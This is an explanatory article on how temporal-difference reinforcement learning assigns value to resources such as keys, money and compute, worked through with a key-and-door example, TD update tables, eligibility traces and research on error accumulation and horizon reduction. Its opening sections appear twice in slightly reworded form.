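# How temporal-difference learning assigns value to money, tools and compute

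## What is a resource worth to a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. After each action, the agent receives a numerical score for the outcome, without being shown the correct action, and adjusts what it does next time. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, one of the field's basic methods, estimates how much reward will follow each situation. It does this by moving each estimate towards the estimate for the next situation.

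In many tasks, the reward comes only at the end of a long chain of steps, and many of those steps go toward getting what the agent needs to finish, such as money, a tool, a charged battery or time on a computer. None of these gives any reward by itself, but a trained agent may still take many extra steps to get them, and it is often right to. We can use one small example to define how much these resources are worth and whether an agent's estimate of that worth is too high or too low.

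### A key, a door and a reward of 10

An agent stands in a corridor with a key on the floor and a locked door some steps further on. It gets no reward for picking up the key and a reward of 10 for opening the door, which ends the task.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, including what it holds. Standing three steps from the door with the key is therefore a different state from standing in the same spot without it. An *action* is a move the agent can make: step left, step right, pick up or open. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action, here 0 for everything except opening the door. An *episode* is one run from start to end. A *resource*, such as the key, is a part of the state that brings no reward itself but makes later reward possible.

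It matters that the state includes the resource. Bista (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the state should summarise everything the agent needs to choose well. Suppose the state recorded only the agent's position, and the agent arrived at the door with the key in half of all episodes. Standing at the door would then have an average value of 5, which is wrong both with the key and without it, and there would be no way to express what the key adds.

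The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Usually the sum is discounted: a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. With r₁ for the next reward, r₂ for the one after it, and so on, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the agent has the key and opens the door on its nth step from now, every earlier reward is 0 and the return is 10γ^(n−1). With γ = 0.9, the return from the same key and door is 10 when the agent is one step away, 9 at two steps, 6.56 at five and 3.49 at eleven.

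*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives three interpretations of the discount factor γ. The agent may care more about rewards that come soon. Or γ may represent the risk that the episode ends early, with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, an agent eleven steps from the door then has a 34.9% chance of reaching it, and multiplying that by the reward of 10 gives the 3.49 above. Or discounting may just be a way to make learning less noisy, since rewards far in the future vary a great deal from one episode to the next. Jensen finds that this last interpretation best fits common practice, because researchers generally evaluate trained agents without a discount.

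### Value belongs to a state and a policy together

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be fixed ("always walk towards the door") or partly random ("walk towards the door four times in five"). A policy's *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows that policy. The formula 10γ^(n−1) is the value of holding the key for an agent that walks straight to the door and opens it. The value is lower for an agent that takes longer.

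Jensen uses a small grid world to show how large this effect can be. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, -100 for walking off a cliff and -1 for every other step. Jensen used TD learning to estimate the value of each square for two agents with the same map and rewards, one that moves at random and one that follows the best route. For the random agent, squares beside the cliff had low values even when they were close to the goal, because that agent fell off so often. For the agent on the best route, every square had a high value.

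The value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. With the key and three steps to go, that is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. This is the Bellman equation, and true values satisfy it in every state. Estimates usually do not satisfy it during training, and TD learning uses the mismatch to update them.

The *critic* is the part of an agent that estimates value, and the *actor* is the part that chooses actions. During training, the actor becomes more likely to choose actions that turn out better than the critic estimated and less likely to choose actions that turn out worse. *Function approximation* means computing the estimates with a formula or neural network shared by many states, instead of storing them in a table with one entry per state. Large problems require it because they have too many states for a table, but correcting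 the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

### Reward and value

The environment supplies reward, but in practice the task's designer decides what earns it. The agent has to work out value, which is a prediction of future reward. An action can earn little reward yet lead to a state of high value, or the reverse. Picking up the key when the door is five more steps away earns a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 6.56. Opening the door earns a reward of 10, but the resulting state is worth 0 because the episode is over.

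The first practical pitfall Bista lists is confusing reward with value. In Bista's example, a drone with a low battery provides network service to people on the ground. Hovering over a crowd brings high reward now. Flying to a charging station brings less now, but an empty battery would end the mission, so the flight may well have the higher return. The drone should therefore recharge, even though battery charge itself brings no reward.

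The distinction between reward and value also matters when the world changes. If someone welds the door shut, the reward for holding the key stays at 0, and the key's correct value drops to 0 at once. The agent's estimate of that value drops only as experience corrects it, and an agent that treated its estimate as a reward would have no reason to stop picking up keys. A designer can produce a similar result directly by giving a reward of, say, 1 for each key collected. Keys are then part of the goal rather than a resource in the sense used here, and if the corridor holds enough of them, the best policy may be to collect keys and never open the door.

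### The worth of one more

So far the key has been worth 10γ^(n−1), but strictly that is the value of a state in which the agent holds a key. What the key itself contributes is the difference between that state and the same state without it. Write m for the number of units the agent holds and s for everything else about the situation. The *marginal worth* of one more unit is then

V(s, m+1) − V(s, m)

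where V is the value function. If no other key exists, the agent without one gets nothing, and the marginal worth of the key is the whole 10γ^(n−1). Now put a spare key nearby, so that an agent at the door without a key can fetch the spare and be back with four extra steps. At γ = 0.9 the state without the key is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56, and the key in hand adds only 3.44. Without discounting or a time limit it would add nothing. A state can be worth a great deal while the resource in it is worth little, simply because the resource is easy to replace.

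Quantity matters too. Suppose three chests replace the door. Each pays 1 and uses up one key, and we ignore discounting for now.

| Keys held | Value of the state | Marginal worth of one more key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |

The first three keys are worth 1 each and the fourth is worth nothing. A key's value depends on the rest of the state as well as the number of keys. Once the agent has emptied one chest, for example, only two more keys can be useful. An agent that has learned "keys are worth 1" is therefore correct for only part of this table.

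Marginal worth can rise as holdings grow. If the original door had two locks that each needed a key, the first key would be worth nothing if the agent couldn't get a second, and the second would be worth the full 10. Money can behave the same way. In a standard textbook exercise, a gambler bets on a coin that comes up heads 40% of the time, and receives a reward of 1 on reaching $100 and 0 otherwise. The value of each sum is the chance of reaching $100 from there with the best betting, which is 0.16 from $25, 0.40 from $50 and 0.64 from $75. An extra dollar therefore adds an average of 0.0064 in the bottom quarter of the range and 0.0144 in the top quarter. The shape of the curve depends on what the agent can get with the resource in the task at hand.

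The idea has a long history outside machine learning. Firms that sell a fixed stock of seats or delivery slots have to decide whether to accept the current customer or keep the space for one who may pay more. *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021) sets out the classical treatment from Talluri and Van Ryzin (2004). With x units of capacity left, the marginal cost of giving one up is V(x) − V(x−1), with both values taken at the next moment, and selling makes sense when the fare is at least that much. After departure, an unsold seat is worth nothing. *Dynamic Demand Management for Parcel Lockers* (2024) derives the same rule for locker space, which is to accept a parcel if and only if its immediate reward is at least the drop in value that accepting it causes. It also proves that this drop never gets smaller as the parcel gets bigger.

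Nobody can compute V exactly in problems of realistic size, so the difference has to be estimated. *Assortment Control Unlocks the Value of Dynamic Pricing in Mixed Last-Mile Delivery* (2026) does this for home delivery. The system learns a value function for the situation just after each customer's decision, then prices an option using the difference between the learned values if the customer accepts and if the customer walks away. This estimate of marginal worth becomes part of the price a customer pays, so an error in it makes the price wrong.

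A critic can misjudge the value of a state and still get a resource's marginal worth right, or the other way round. For the agent at the door, the true values are 10 with the key and 0 without it, so the key is worth 10. A critic that estimates 13 and 3 is wrong about both states but right about the key. A critic that estimates 10 and 4 is right about the state with the key but values the key at only 6. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) argue in *Relative Value Learning* that the difference is what matters for choosing actions, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change the ranking of actions. They built a critic that takes in two states and estimates only the difference between their values. On 49 Atari games it performed competitively with standard PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training method with an actor and a critic). This is decent evidence that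 an agent can act well on differences alone, but it doesn't show that ordinary critics estimate those differences correctly.

A constant error in the critic's estimates can change the agent's choices at the end of an episode, because the value of a finished episode is 0 by definition and doesn't include the error. Suppose the critic estimates a value of 13 for standing at the door with the key. Opening the door yields 10 and then nothing, while waiting one step appears to yield 0.9 × 13 = 11.7. An agent that chose by this comparison would keep waiting at the door, at least until further training corrected the estimate. Höftmann and colleagues had to construct separate learning targets for final states for a related reason, since a critic that learns only differences between values provides no absolute value to compare with 0.

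### Too high or too low, by which yardstick?

An estimate is too high if it exceeds the state's true worth, which can be defined in at least three ways. The *best-policy value* is what the state would yield to an agent that acted perfectly from there on. The *present-policy value* is what it yields to this agent, with its current habits and mistakes. The *undiscounted return over the real length of the task* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects before the task ends.

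In a harder version of the example, the key takes some skill to use. The lock is stiff, a wrong turn snaps the key and ends the episode, and the agent turns it correctly 5% of the time. At the door, the key is worth 10 under the best policy and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 under the agent's own. A critic's estimate of 0.5 is therefore correct for the agent's current policy but a twentieth of what the key could yield, while an estimate of 10 is correct for skilled use but twenty times too high for this agent. An estimate of 4 is wrong for both policies, since it is too low for the best one and too high for the agent's own.

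In the next case, the agent is further back, with eleven steps to go and γ = 0.9. This case adds the undiscounted sum of rewards as a measure. Because that sum also depends on who is acting, there are four figures.

| Who uses the key | Discounted value | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with the best policy | 3.49 | 10 |
| The present agent (right 5% of the time) | 0.17 | 0.5 |

All four are correct values for the key. The undiscounted column also depends on when the task actually ends. If the agent works in a setting that stops after eight steps, the key is worth 0 there, whatever value a critic learned in longer episodes. Researchers usually train with a discount and evaluate without one, as Jensen notes, so in this example a critic's estimate and an agent's test score can differ by a factor of three even when both are correct.

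The right yardstick depends on the question. A critic that learns from the present agent's behaviour should be judged against the present-policy value, because that is its target. The best-policy value is the one to use when judging whether the agent is neglecting something useful. For example, if a key costs 2, buying it might lose the present agent 1.5 on average but gain 8 for an agent that has mastered the lock. Refusing to buy is correct for the present agent, but possibly a poor decision over the course of training if some practice would teach it to use the lock. I would not call the refusal an undervaluation without saying which value is meant, and many disputes about over- and undervaluing are probably disagreements about which value to use.

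## What is a resource worth to a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts what it does next time, without being shown the correct action. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, one of the field's basic methods, estimates how much reward will follow each situation by moving each estimate towards the estimate for the next situation.

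In many tasks, the reward comes only at the end of a long chain of steps, many of which involve acquiring resources that make the reward possible, such as money, a tool, a charged battery or computer time. None of these gives any reward by itself, but a trained agent may still go well out of its way to get them, and it is often right to do so. We need a few definitions to say how much these resources are worth and whether an agent's estimate is too high or too low, and one small example can illustrate them all.

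### A key, a door and a reward of 10

An agent stands in a corridor where a key lies on the floor. Picking up the key gives no reward. A locked door is some steps further on, and opening it gives a reward of 10 and ends the task.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, including what it holds. Standing three steps from the door with the key is therefore a different state from standing in the same spot without it. An *action* is a move the agent can make, here step left, step right, pick up or open. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action, which in this example is 0 for everything except opening the door. An *episode* is one run from start to end. A *resource* is a part of the state, such as the key, that brings no reward itself but makes later reward possible.

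The state needs to include the resource. More generally, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), the state should summarise everything the agent needs to choose well. Suppose the state recorded only the agent's position, and the agent arrived at the door with the key in half of all episodes. Standing at the door would then have an average value of 5, which is wrong both with and without the key, and the agent would have no way to represent what the key adds.

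The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Usually the sum is discounted: a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. With r₁ for the next reward, r₂ for the one after it, and so on, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the agent holds the key and needs n more steps, including the one that opens the door, every reward before the last is 0 and the return is 10γ^(n−1). With γ = 0.9, the return for the same key and door is 10 at one step away, 9 at two, 6.56 at five and 3.49 at eleven.

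*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) offers three interpretations of the discount factor γ. The first is that an agent may simply care more about rewards that come soon. The second is that γ may represent the risk that the episode ends early, which happens with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, an agent eleven steps from the door would have a 34.9% chance of reaching it, and multiplying that by the reward of 10 gives the 3.49 above. The third is that discounting may only serve to make learning less noisy, since rewards far in the future vary a great deal between episodes. Jensen finds that this third interpretation best fits common practice, because researchers generally evaluate trained agents without a discount.

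### Value belongs to a state and a policy together

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be fixed ("always walk towards the door") or partly random ("walk towards the door four times in five"). The *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows a given policy. The formula 10γ^(n−1) is the value of holding the key for an agent that walks straight to the door and opens it, and the value is lower for an agent that takes longer.

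A small grid world in Jensen's paper shows how large this effect can be. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, −100 for walking off a cliff and −1 for every other step. With the same map and rewards, TD learning estimated the value of each square twice, once for an agent that moves at random and once for an agent that follows the best route. Every square had a high value for the agent on the best route, but squares beside the cliff had low values for the random agent, even when they were close to the goal, because it fell off so often.

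By the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. With the key and three steps to go, the value is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. True values satisfy this equation in every state. Estimates in the middle of training usually do not, and TD learning uses the mismatch to update them.

A *critic* is the part of an agent that estimates value, while the actor is the part that chooses actions. During training, the actor becomes more likely to choose actions that turn out better than the critic estimated and less likely to choose those that turn out worse. *Function approximation* means computing the estimates with a formula or neural network that many states share, instead of a table with one entry per state. Large problems require it because they have far more states than any table could hold, but correcting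 the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

### Reward and value

The environment supplies reward, though in practice the task's designer decides what earns it. Value is a prediction of future reward, which the agent has to work out. An action can bring little reward but lead to a state of high value, or the reverse. Picking up the key when the door is five further steps away brings a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 6.56. Opening the door brings a reward of 10 and leads to a state worth 0, because the episode is over.

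Bista lists confusing reward with value as the first of several practical pitfalls, and gives the example of a drone that serves people on the ground and is low on battery. Hovering over a crowd brings high reward now. Flying to a charging station brings less now, but an empty battery would end the mission, so the flight may well have the higher return. The drone should therefore seek battery charge, even though charge itself brings no reward.

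Reward and value also respond differently when the world changes. If someone welds the door shut, the reward for holding the key stays at 0, and the key's correct value immediately drops to 0. The agent's estimate of that value drops only as experience corrects it, and an agent that treated its estimate as a reward would have no reason to stop picking up keys. A designer can also make an agent keep collecting keys by giving it a reward of, for example, 1 for each one. Keys are then part of the goal rather than a resource in the sense used here, and if the corridor holds enough of them, the best policy may be to leave the door unopened.

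### The worth of one more

So far the key has been worth 10γ^(n−1), but strictly that is the value of a state in which the agent holds a key. What the key itself contributes is the difference between that state and the same state without it. Write m for the number of units the agent holds and s for everything else about the situation. The *marginal worth* of one more unit is then

V(s, m+1) − V(s, m)

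where V is the value function. If no other key exists, the agent without one gets nothing, and the marginal worth of the key is the whole 10γ^(n−1). Now put a spare key nearby, so that an agent at the door without a key can fetch the spare and be back with four extra steps. At γ = 0.9 the state without the key is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56, and the key in hand adds only 3.44. Without discounting or a time limit it would add nothing. A state can be worth a great deal while the resource in it is worth little, simply because the resource is easy to replace.

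The quantity of a resource also affects its value. In a variant of the example that ignores discounting for now, three chests replace the door. Each chest pays 1 and uses up one key.

| Keys held | Value of the state | Marginal worth of one more key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |

The first three keys are worth 1 each and the fourth is worth nothing. The rest of the state matters as much as the number of keys, because once the agent has emptied one chest, only two more keys are useful. An agent that has learned "keys are worth 1" is therefore right about only part of this table.

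Marginal worth can rise as holdings grow. If the original door had two locks, each needing its own key, a single key would be worth nothing with no other key available, while the key that completed the pair would be worth the full 10. The same can happen with money. In a standard textbook exercise, a gambler bets on a coin that comes up heads 40% of the time, and receives a reward of 1 on reaching $100 and 0 otherwise. The value of each sum is the chance of reaching $100 from there with the best betting, which is 0.16 from $25, 0.40 from $50 and 0.64 from $75. A dollar in the bottom quarter of the range therefore adds 0.0064 on average, and a dollar in the top quarter adds 0.0144. The shape of the value curve depends on what the resource makes possible in the task, even when the resource is money.

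The idea has a long history outside machine learning. Firms that sell a fixed stock of seats or delivery slots have to decide whether to accept the current customer or keep the space for one who may pay more. *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021) presents the classical treatment from Talluri and Van Ryzin's 2004 work. With x units of capacity left, the marginal cost of giving one up is V(x) − V(x−1), with both values taken at the next moment, and selling makes sense when the fare is at least that much. After departure, an unsold seat is worth nothing. *Dynamic Demand Management for Parcel Lockers* (2024) derives the same rule for locker space, accepting a parcel if and only if its immediate reward is at least the drop in value that accepting it causes. The paper also proves that this drop never gets smaller as the parcel gets bigger.

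Nobody can compute V exactly in problems of realistic size, so the difference has to be estimated. *Assortment Control Unlocks the Value of Dynamic Pricing in Mixed Last-Mile Delivery* (2026) estimates it for the final leg of parcel delivery. The system learns a value function for the situation just after each customer's decision, and prices an option using the difference in learned value between the customer accepting and opting out. An error in that difference therefore makes the price someone pays wrong.

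A critic can be wrong about the value of states and still be right about the marginal worth of a resource. For the agent at the door, the true values are 10 with the key and 0 without, so the key is worth 10. A critic that estimates 13 and 3 is wrong about both states but right about the key. One that estimates 10 and 4 is right about the state with the key but puts the key's worth at 6. *Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) argues that only differences in value matter for choosing actions, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change how the actions rank. Its critic takes in two states and estimates only the difference between them. On 49 Atari games it performed competitively with standard PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training method with an actor and a critic). This is decent evidence that an agent can act well on differences alone,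 but not that ordinary critics get the differences right.

A constant error in the critic's estimates can change the agent's choice near the end of an episode, because the value of a finished episode is 0 by definition and doesn't include the error. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 13 to being at the door with the key. Opening the door yields 10 and ends the episode, while waiting one step appears to yield 0.9 × 13 = 11.7. An agent that chose by this comparison would keep waiting, at least until further training corrected the estimate. Höftmann and colleagues had to construct separate learning targets for final states for a related reason, since a critic that learns only differences between values has no absolute value to compare with 0.

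### Too high or too low, by which yardstick?

Calling an estimate too high requires a true worth to compare it with, and there are at least three candidates. The *best-policy value* is what the agent would get from the state if it acted optimally from then on. The *present-policy value* is what it would get by following its current policy, mistakes included. The *undiscounted return over the real length of the task* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects before the task actually ends.

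Suppose the lock is now stiff, so the key takes skill to use. A wrong turn snaps the key and ends the episode, and the agent turns it correctly 5% of the time. At the door, the key is worth 10 under the best policy and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 under the agent's own. A critic that estimates 0.5 is correct about the agent's current policy, but an estimate of 10, which is correct for the best policy, overvalues the key twentyfold for this agent. An estimate of 4 is too high for the agent's policy and too low for the best one.

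The agent now starts further back, with eleven steps to go and γ = 0.9. A plain sum of rewards also depends on who is acting, so there are four figures.

| Who uses the key | Discounted value | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with the best policy | 3.49 | 10 |
| The present agent (right 5% of the time) | 0.17 | 0.5 |

All four are correct values for the key. The undiscounted column also depends on when the task actually ends. If the task stops after eight steps, the key is worth 0 to the agent, regardless of what a critic learned in longer episodes. Researchers usually train with a discount and evaluate without one, so in this example a critic's estimate and an agent's test score can differ by a factor of almost three even when both are correct.

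A critic that learns from the agent's present behaviour should be judged against the present-policy value, because that is its target. The best-policy value is more relevant to whether the agent is neglecting something useful. Suppose a key costs 2, and buying it loses the present agent 1.5 on average but gains 8 for an agent that has mastered the lock. The present agent is right not to buy the key, but if some practice would teach it the lock, refusing may be a poor decision over the course of training.

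Researchers can rarely compute the best-policy value outside toy problems, but they can estimate the present-policy value by letting the agent continue from the same state many times and averaging the returns. This average is called a *Monte Carlo estimate*. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) treated the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes of the current policy as the true value in simulated control tasks. Compared with that average, the existing methods it tested clearly overestimated value.

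Recent work on language models also estimates a state's value by averaging over sampled continuations. A state is a question plus a partly written answer, and the reward comes when the answer is complete. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026), the average is the success rate. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) samples 256 continuations per state. At the last position it tested, an ordinary PPO critic had a mean squared error of about 0.15, compared with about 0.05 for the paper's proposed critic. If returns run from 0 to 1, the ordinary critic was typically off by almost 0.4.

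Studies that measure the reference value in the same way can still reach different conclusions about a critic. *Start Classifying* (2026), which also used 256 continuations per state, found that a standard critic estimated too high where success was unlikely and too low where success was likely. The paper writes its reference value as V*, which textbooks reserve for the value of the best policy, but an average over sampled continuations measures the value of the policy that produced them.

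A resource's marginal worth is a difference between two such averages, one over episodes that start with the key and another over episodes that start from the same spot without it. With the stiff lock, a single episode returns either 0 or 10, so estimating the key's worth of 0.5 takes many episodes. Over 256 episodes, the average has a standard error of about 0.14, which is small enough to distinguish a key worth 0.5 from one worth 10, but too large to distinguish it reliably from one worth 0.4.

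## How does temporal-difference learning carry reward back to the moment a resource is acquired?

A Monte Carlo estimate has to wait for the end of an episode, because the agent does not know the return until then. TD learning corrects the estimate for a state one step after the agent leaves it. Its simplest version, TD(0), applies this rule after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, r is the reward for that step, and s′ is the state it has reached. The term in brackets is the *TD error*, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for s′, minus the estimate for s. The *learning rate* α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in one update. Learning from a target that contains an estimate, as r + γV(s′) does, is called *bootstrapping*.

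### Fourteen trips to the door

Suppose the agent has just picked up the key and, five steps later, opens the door for a reward of 10. It makes the same trip in every episode, with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and every estimate starting at 0.

Value moves back by one state per episode. In episode 1, the first four steps have a TD error of 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 and change nothing. The fifth step, opening the door, has an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the estimate for standing at the door with the key rises to 5. In episode 2, the step that brings the agent to the door has an error of 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, which raises the estimate for the state before it to 2.5. Opening the door then raises the estimate for standing there with the key to 7.5.

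| After episode | 5 steps to go (key just picked up) | 4 steps | 3 steps | 2 steps | 1 step (at the door) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 6.88 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.88 | 5 | 8.13 | 9.69 |
| 9 | 5 | 7.46 | 9.10 | 9.80 | 9.98 |
| 14 | 9.10 | 9.71 | 9.94 | 9.99 | 10.00 |
| 20 | 9.94 | 9.99 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

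The key state first gains value in episode 5, when it reaches 0.3125, and passes 9 in episode 14. After n episodes, a state k steps from the reward stands at

10 × P(Bin(n, 0.5) ≥ k)

where Bin(n, 0.5) is the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. The coin appears because each update averages a state's old value with the old value of its successor. The chance of at least k heads obeys the same rule: if the last toss is tails, the earlier tosses must already contain k heads, and if it is heads, k − 1 are enough. A different learning rate amounts to a biased coin. With α = 0.1, the key state still gains its first value in episode 5, but only 0.0001 of it, and it does not pass 9 until episode 78.

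The agent picks up the key in the step just before these five. The TD error of that step is the estimate for the key state minus the estimate for the state before it. This error stays at 0 through episode 5, peaks at 2.46 in episodes 10 and 11, and falls to 0.15 by episode 21. The actor learns from it, so most of the reinforcement for the pick-up comes in the middle of training. The error later vanishes because the critic already predicts the reward from the state before the pick-up, even though the key is still just as useful.

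During this training the agent never walks the corridor without the key, so its value estimates for those states stay at their starting value of 0, and it learns a marginal value of 10 − 0 = 10 for the key. That is correct if no other key exists. If there were a spare key nearby, 10 would be too high, but every number in the table would be the same.

### Reaching further back in one update

The agent can speed this up by looking more than one step ahead before it bootstraps. The *n-step return* adds up the next n rewards and then the estimate for the state the agent has reached:

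r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 2, value moves back two states per episode. With n = 5, the return from the key state includes the reward itself, and the target equals the Monte Carlo target.

*Eligibility traces* blend all these lengths. Each state has a trace, which rises to 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor γλ on every later step, where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. Every TD error updates all recently visited states in proportion to their traces. With λ = 0.9, the key state's trace has shrunk to 0.9⁴ = 0.656 by the time the door opens in episode 1, so the error of 10 immediately raises the key's value by 0.5 × 10 × 0.656 = 3.28. Setting λ = 0 gives TD(0), and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo targets in this example.

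| Method | Episode in which the key state first gains value | Value after that episode | Episode in which it passes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | 5 | 0.31 | 14 |
| 2-step return | 3 | 1.25 | 9 |
| Traces with λ = 0.9 | 1 | 3.28 | 6 |
| 5-step return or Monte Carlo | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Two other methods, RUDDER and Temporal Value Transport, move credit directly to a much earlier step (see the section on undervalued resources).

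Replay instead reduces the number of real trips needed. The agent stores each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) and repeats the update later without acting again. If it makes one trip and then replays the five transitions in their original order thirteen times, the key state's value reaches 9.10, the same as after fourteen real trips. Replaying them backwards from the door is faster. After a single trip, one backward pass carries value all the way to the key state, raising it to 0.31, and ten backward passes raise it above 9. Deep reinforcement learning systems commonly draw stored transitions at random, which carries value back at a speed somewhere between those of the two orders.

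So far the agent has estimated the value of states. To choose between actions, it can learn a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent really takes next. Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a), the estimate for the best-looking next action, whatever the agent does. On a fixed trip the two give identical numbers. Now suppose that on each step after the pick-up the agent experiments one time in ten, and that every experiment loses the key and ends the episode. SARSA's estimate for picking up the key settles around 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90, the present-policy value. Q-learning's settles at 10, the best-policy value. (The maximum also biases estimates upwards when they are noisy, a problem for a later section.)

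### Is Monte Carlo simply better here?

In the comparison above, Monte Carlo learning reaches 9 in four episodes and TD(0) needs fourteen, but TD(0) has some advantage when outcomes vary because its estimates fluctuate less. If the door jams at random in half of all episodes, the return is 0 or 10 and the key is worth 5. In the long run, a Monte Carlo estimate with α = 0.5 varies around 5 with a standard deviation of 2.9, because the latest episode always accounts for half of the estimate. Under TD(0), the standard deviation of the key state's estimate is only 1.6, because each of the five updates smooths out some of the noise.

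But lowering a Monte Carlo learner's learning rate to about 0.18 makes it as steady as the TD learner, and its value estimate would still pass 9 in twelve episodes with the original door, which never jams. TD learning therefore has no real advantage over a well-tuned Monte Carlo learner on a single corridor.

TD learning has an advantage over Monte Carlo when different paths lead to the same state. Suppose a second key is in a side room that opens onto the same corridor. The first time the agent fetches that key and steps into the corridor, TD(0) updates towards an estimate built from every earlier trip with the first key, while a Monte Carlo learner updates towards the reward at the door on that one trip, either 0 or 10. Tasks with money have many such shared states, because a coin buys the same things however the agent earned it. TD learning can also update during an episode that has not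 ended, or may never end. Bista's list of practical pitfalls includes trusting Monte Carlo estimates too early and forgetting that TD bootstraps.

### How small errors add up

The estimates in the first table all approach 10 because the trip never varies and a lookup table can store each state's value exactly. A neural network gets most states' values slightly wrong, and bootstrapping passes those errors to the estimates for earlier states.

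*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) derives how much reaches the start of the chain, for a task of H steps without discounting. Write εₜ for the error in the estimate at step t compared with the true value, and eₜ for the mismatch between that estimate and its one-step target. Subtracting the Bellman equation for the true values gives eₜ = εₜ − εₜ₊₁. Adding this up from the first step to the last cancels everything in between, and since the value at the end is exactly known,

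ε₀ = e₀ + e₁ + … + e_(H−1)

The error at the first step is therefore the sum of all the local mismatches. If each estimate is 0.1 above its target, the agent overvalues a key five steps from the reward by 0.5. At 500 steps, it overvalues the key by 50, although the reward is only 10. If the mismatches instead vary independently around zero, with a typical size of 0.1, they partly cancel, and the typical error over 500 steps is 0.1 × √500, or about 2.2.

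Longer backups mean fewer links, but they bring in a different error. For n-step targets, the paper gives the squared error at the start as approximately

(H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × Ā²

where L is the mean squared mismatch and Ā is the average difference in value between the recorded actions and those the learner's own policy would choose. The second term arises because an n-step return includes rewards that followed from someone else's actions. It vanishes at n = 1. Take H = 500 and a typical mismatch of 0.1, and suppose it stays at 0.1 when n rises to 50. If recorded actions fall short by only 0.001 each, the error drops from 2.2 to about 0.6. If they fall short by 0.02 each, it rises to almost 10. Whether a longer backup helps thus depends heavily on how good the recorded behaviour was.

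### Horizon reduction

This problem is most severe in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try new actions. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked whether long chains of updates stop such agents from improving with more data.

Their cleanest experiment uses a combination lock with H states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the beginning. Every step gives a reward of −1 except the last, which gives 0. They trained DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, once with one-step targets and once with 64-step targets, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. On the longest lock, value has to pass through about 4,096 successive updates with one-step targets and 64 with 64-step targets. The optimal values were the same for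 both, and the data covered all the segments each method needed.

The one-step learner's performance fell faster as the task got longer. The two learners had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap grew with distance from the end of the task. A larger network, a lower learning rate or slower-changing targets helped little or not at all. Practitioners can easily monitor TD error during training, but in this experiment a low error did not show that the critic correctly valued the early states, which include those where an agent acquires resources at the beginning of a long task.

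The larger study used four simulated robot tasks: stacking and moving cubes, two versions of a button puzzle, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. Park and colleagues generated datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions, the largest a thousand times the usual size, and simplified the tasks by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images. None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all failed completely on the hardest cube task. Networks of up to 591 million parameters, about 35 times larger than the originals, improved results on some tasks but did not master them.

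Switching one of these methods from one-step to n-step targets, with the same network and training objective, substantially improved its performance on many of the tasks. Splitting the policy into one part that picks a nearby subgoal and another that works out how to reach it also helped, but on a different set of tasks. The paper's method, SHARSA, combines both changes and was the only one to achieve non-trivial results on all four tasks, though no method mastered them all. The lock experiment is good evidence that errors accumulate through bootstrapping. The robot results are harder to interpret, because part of the difficulty evidently lay in choosing actions rather than estimating values.

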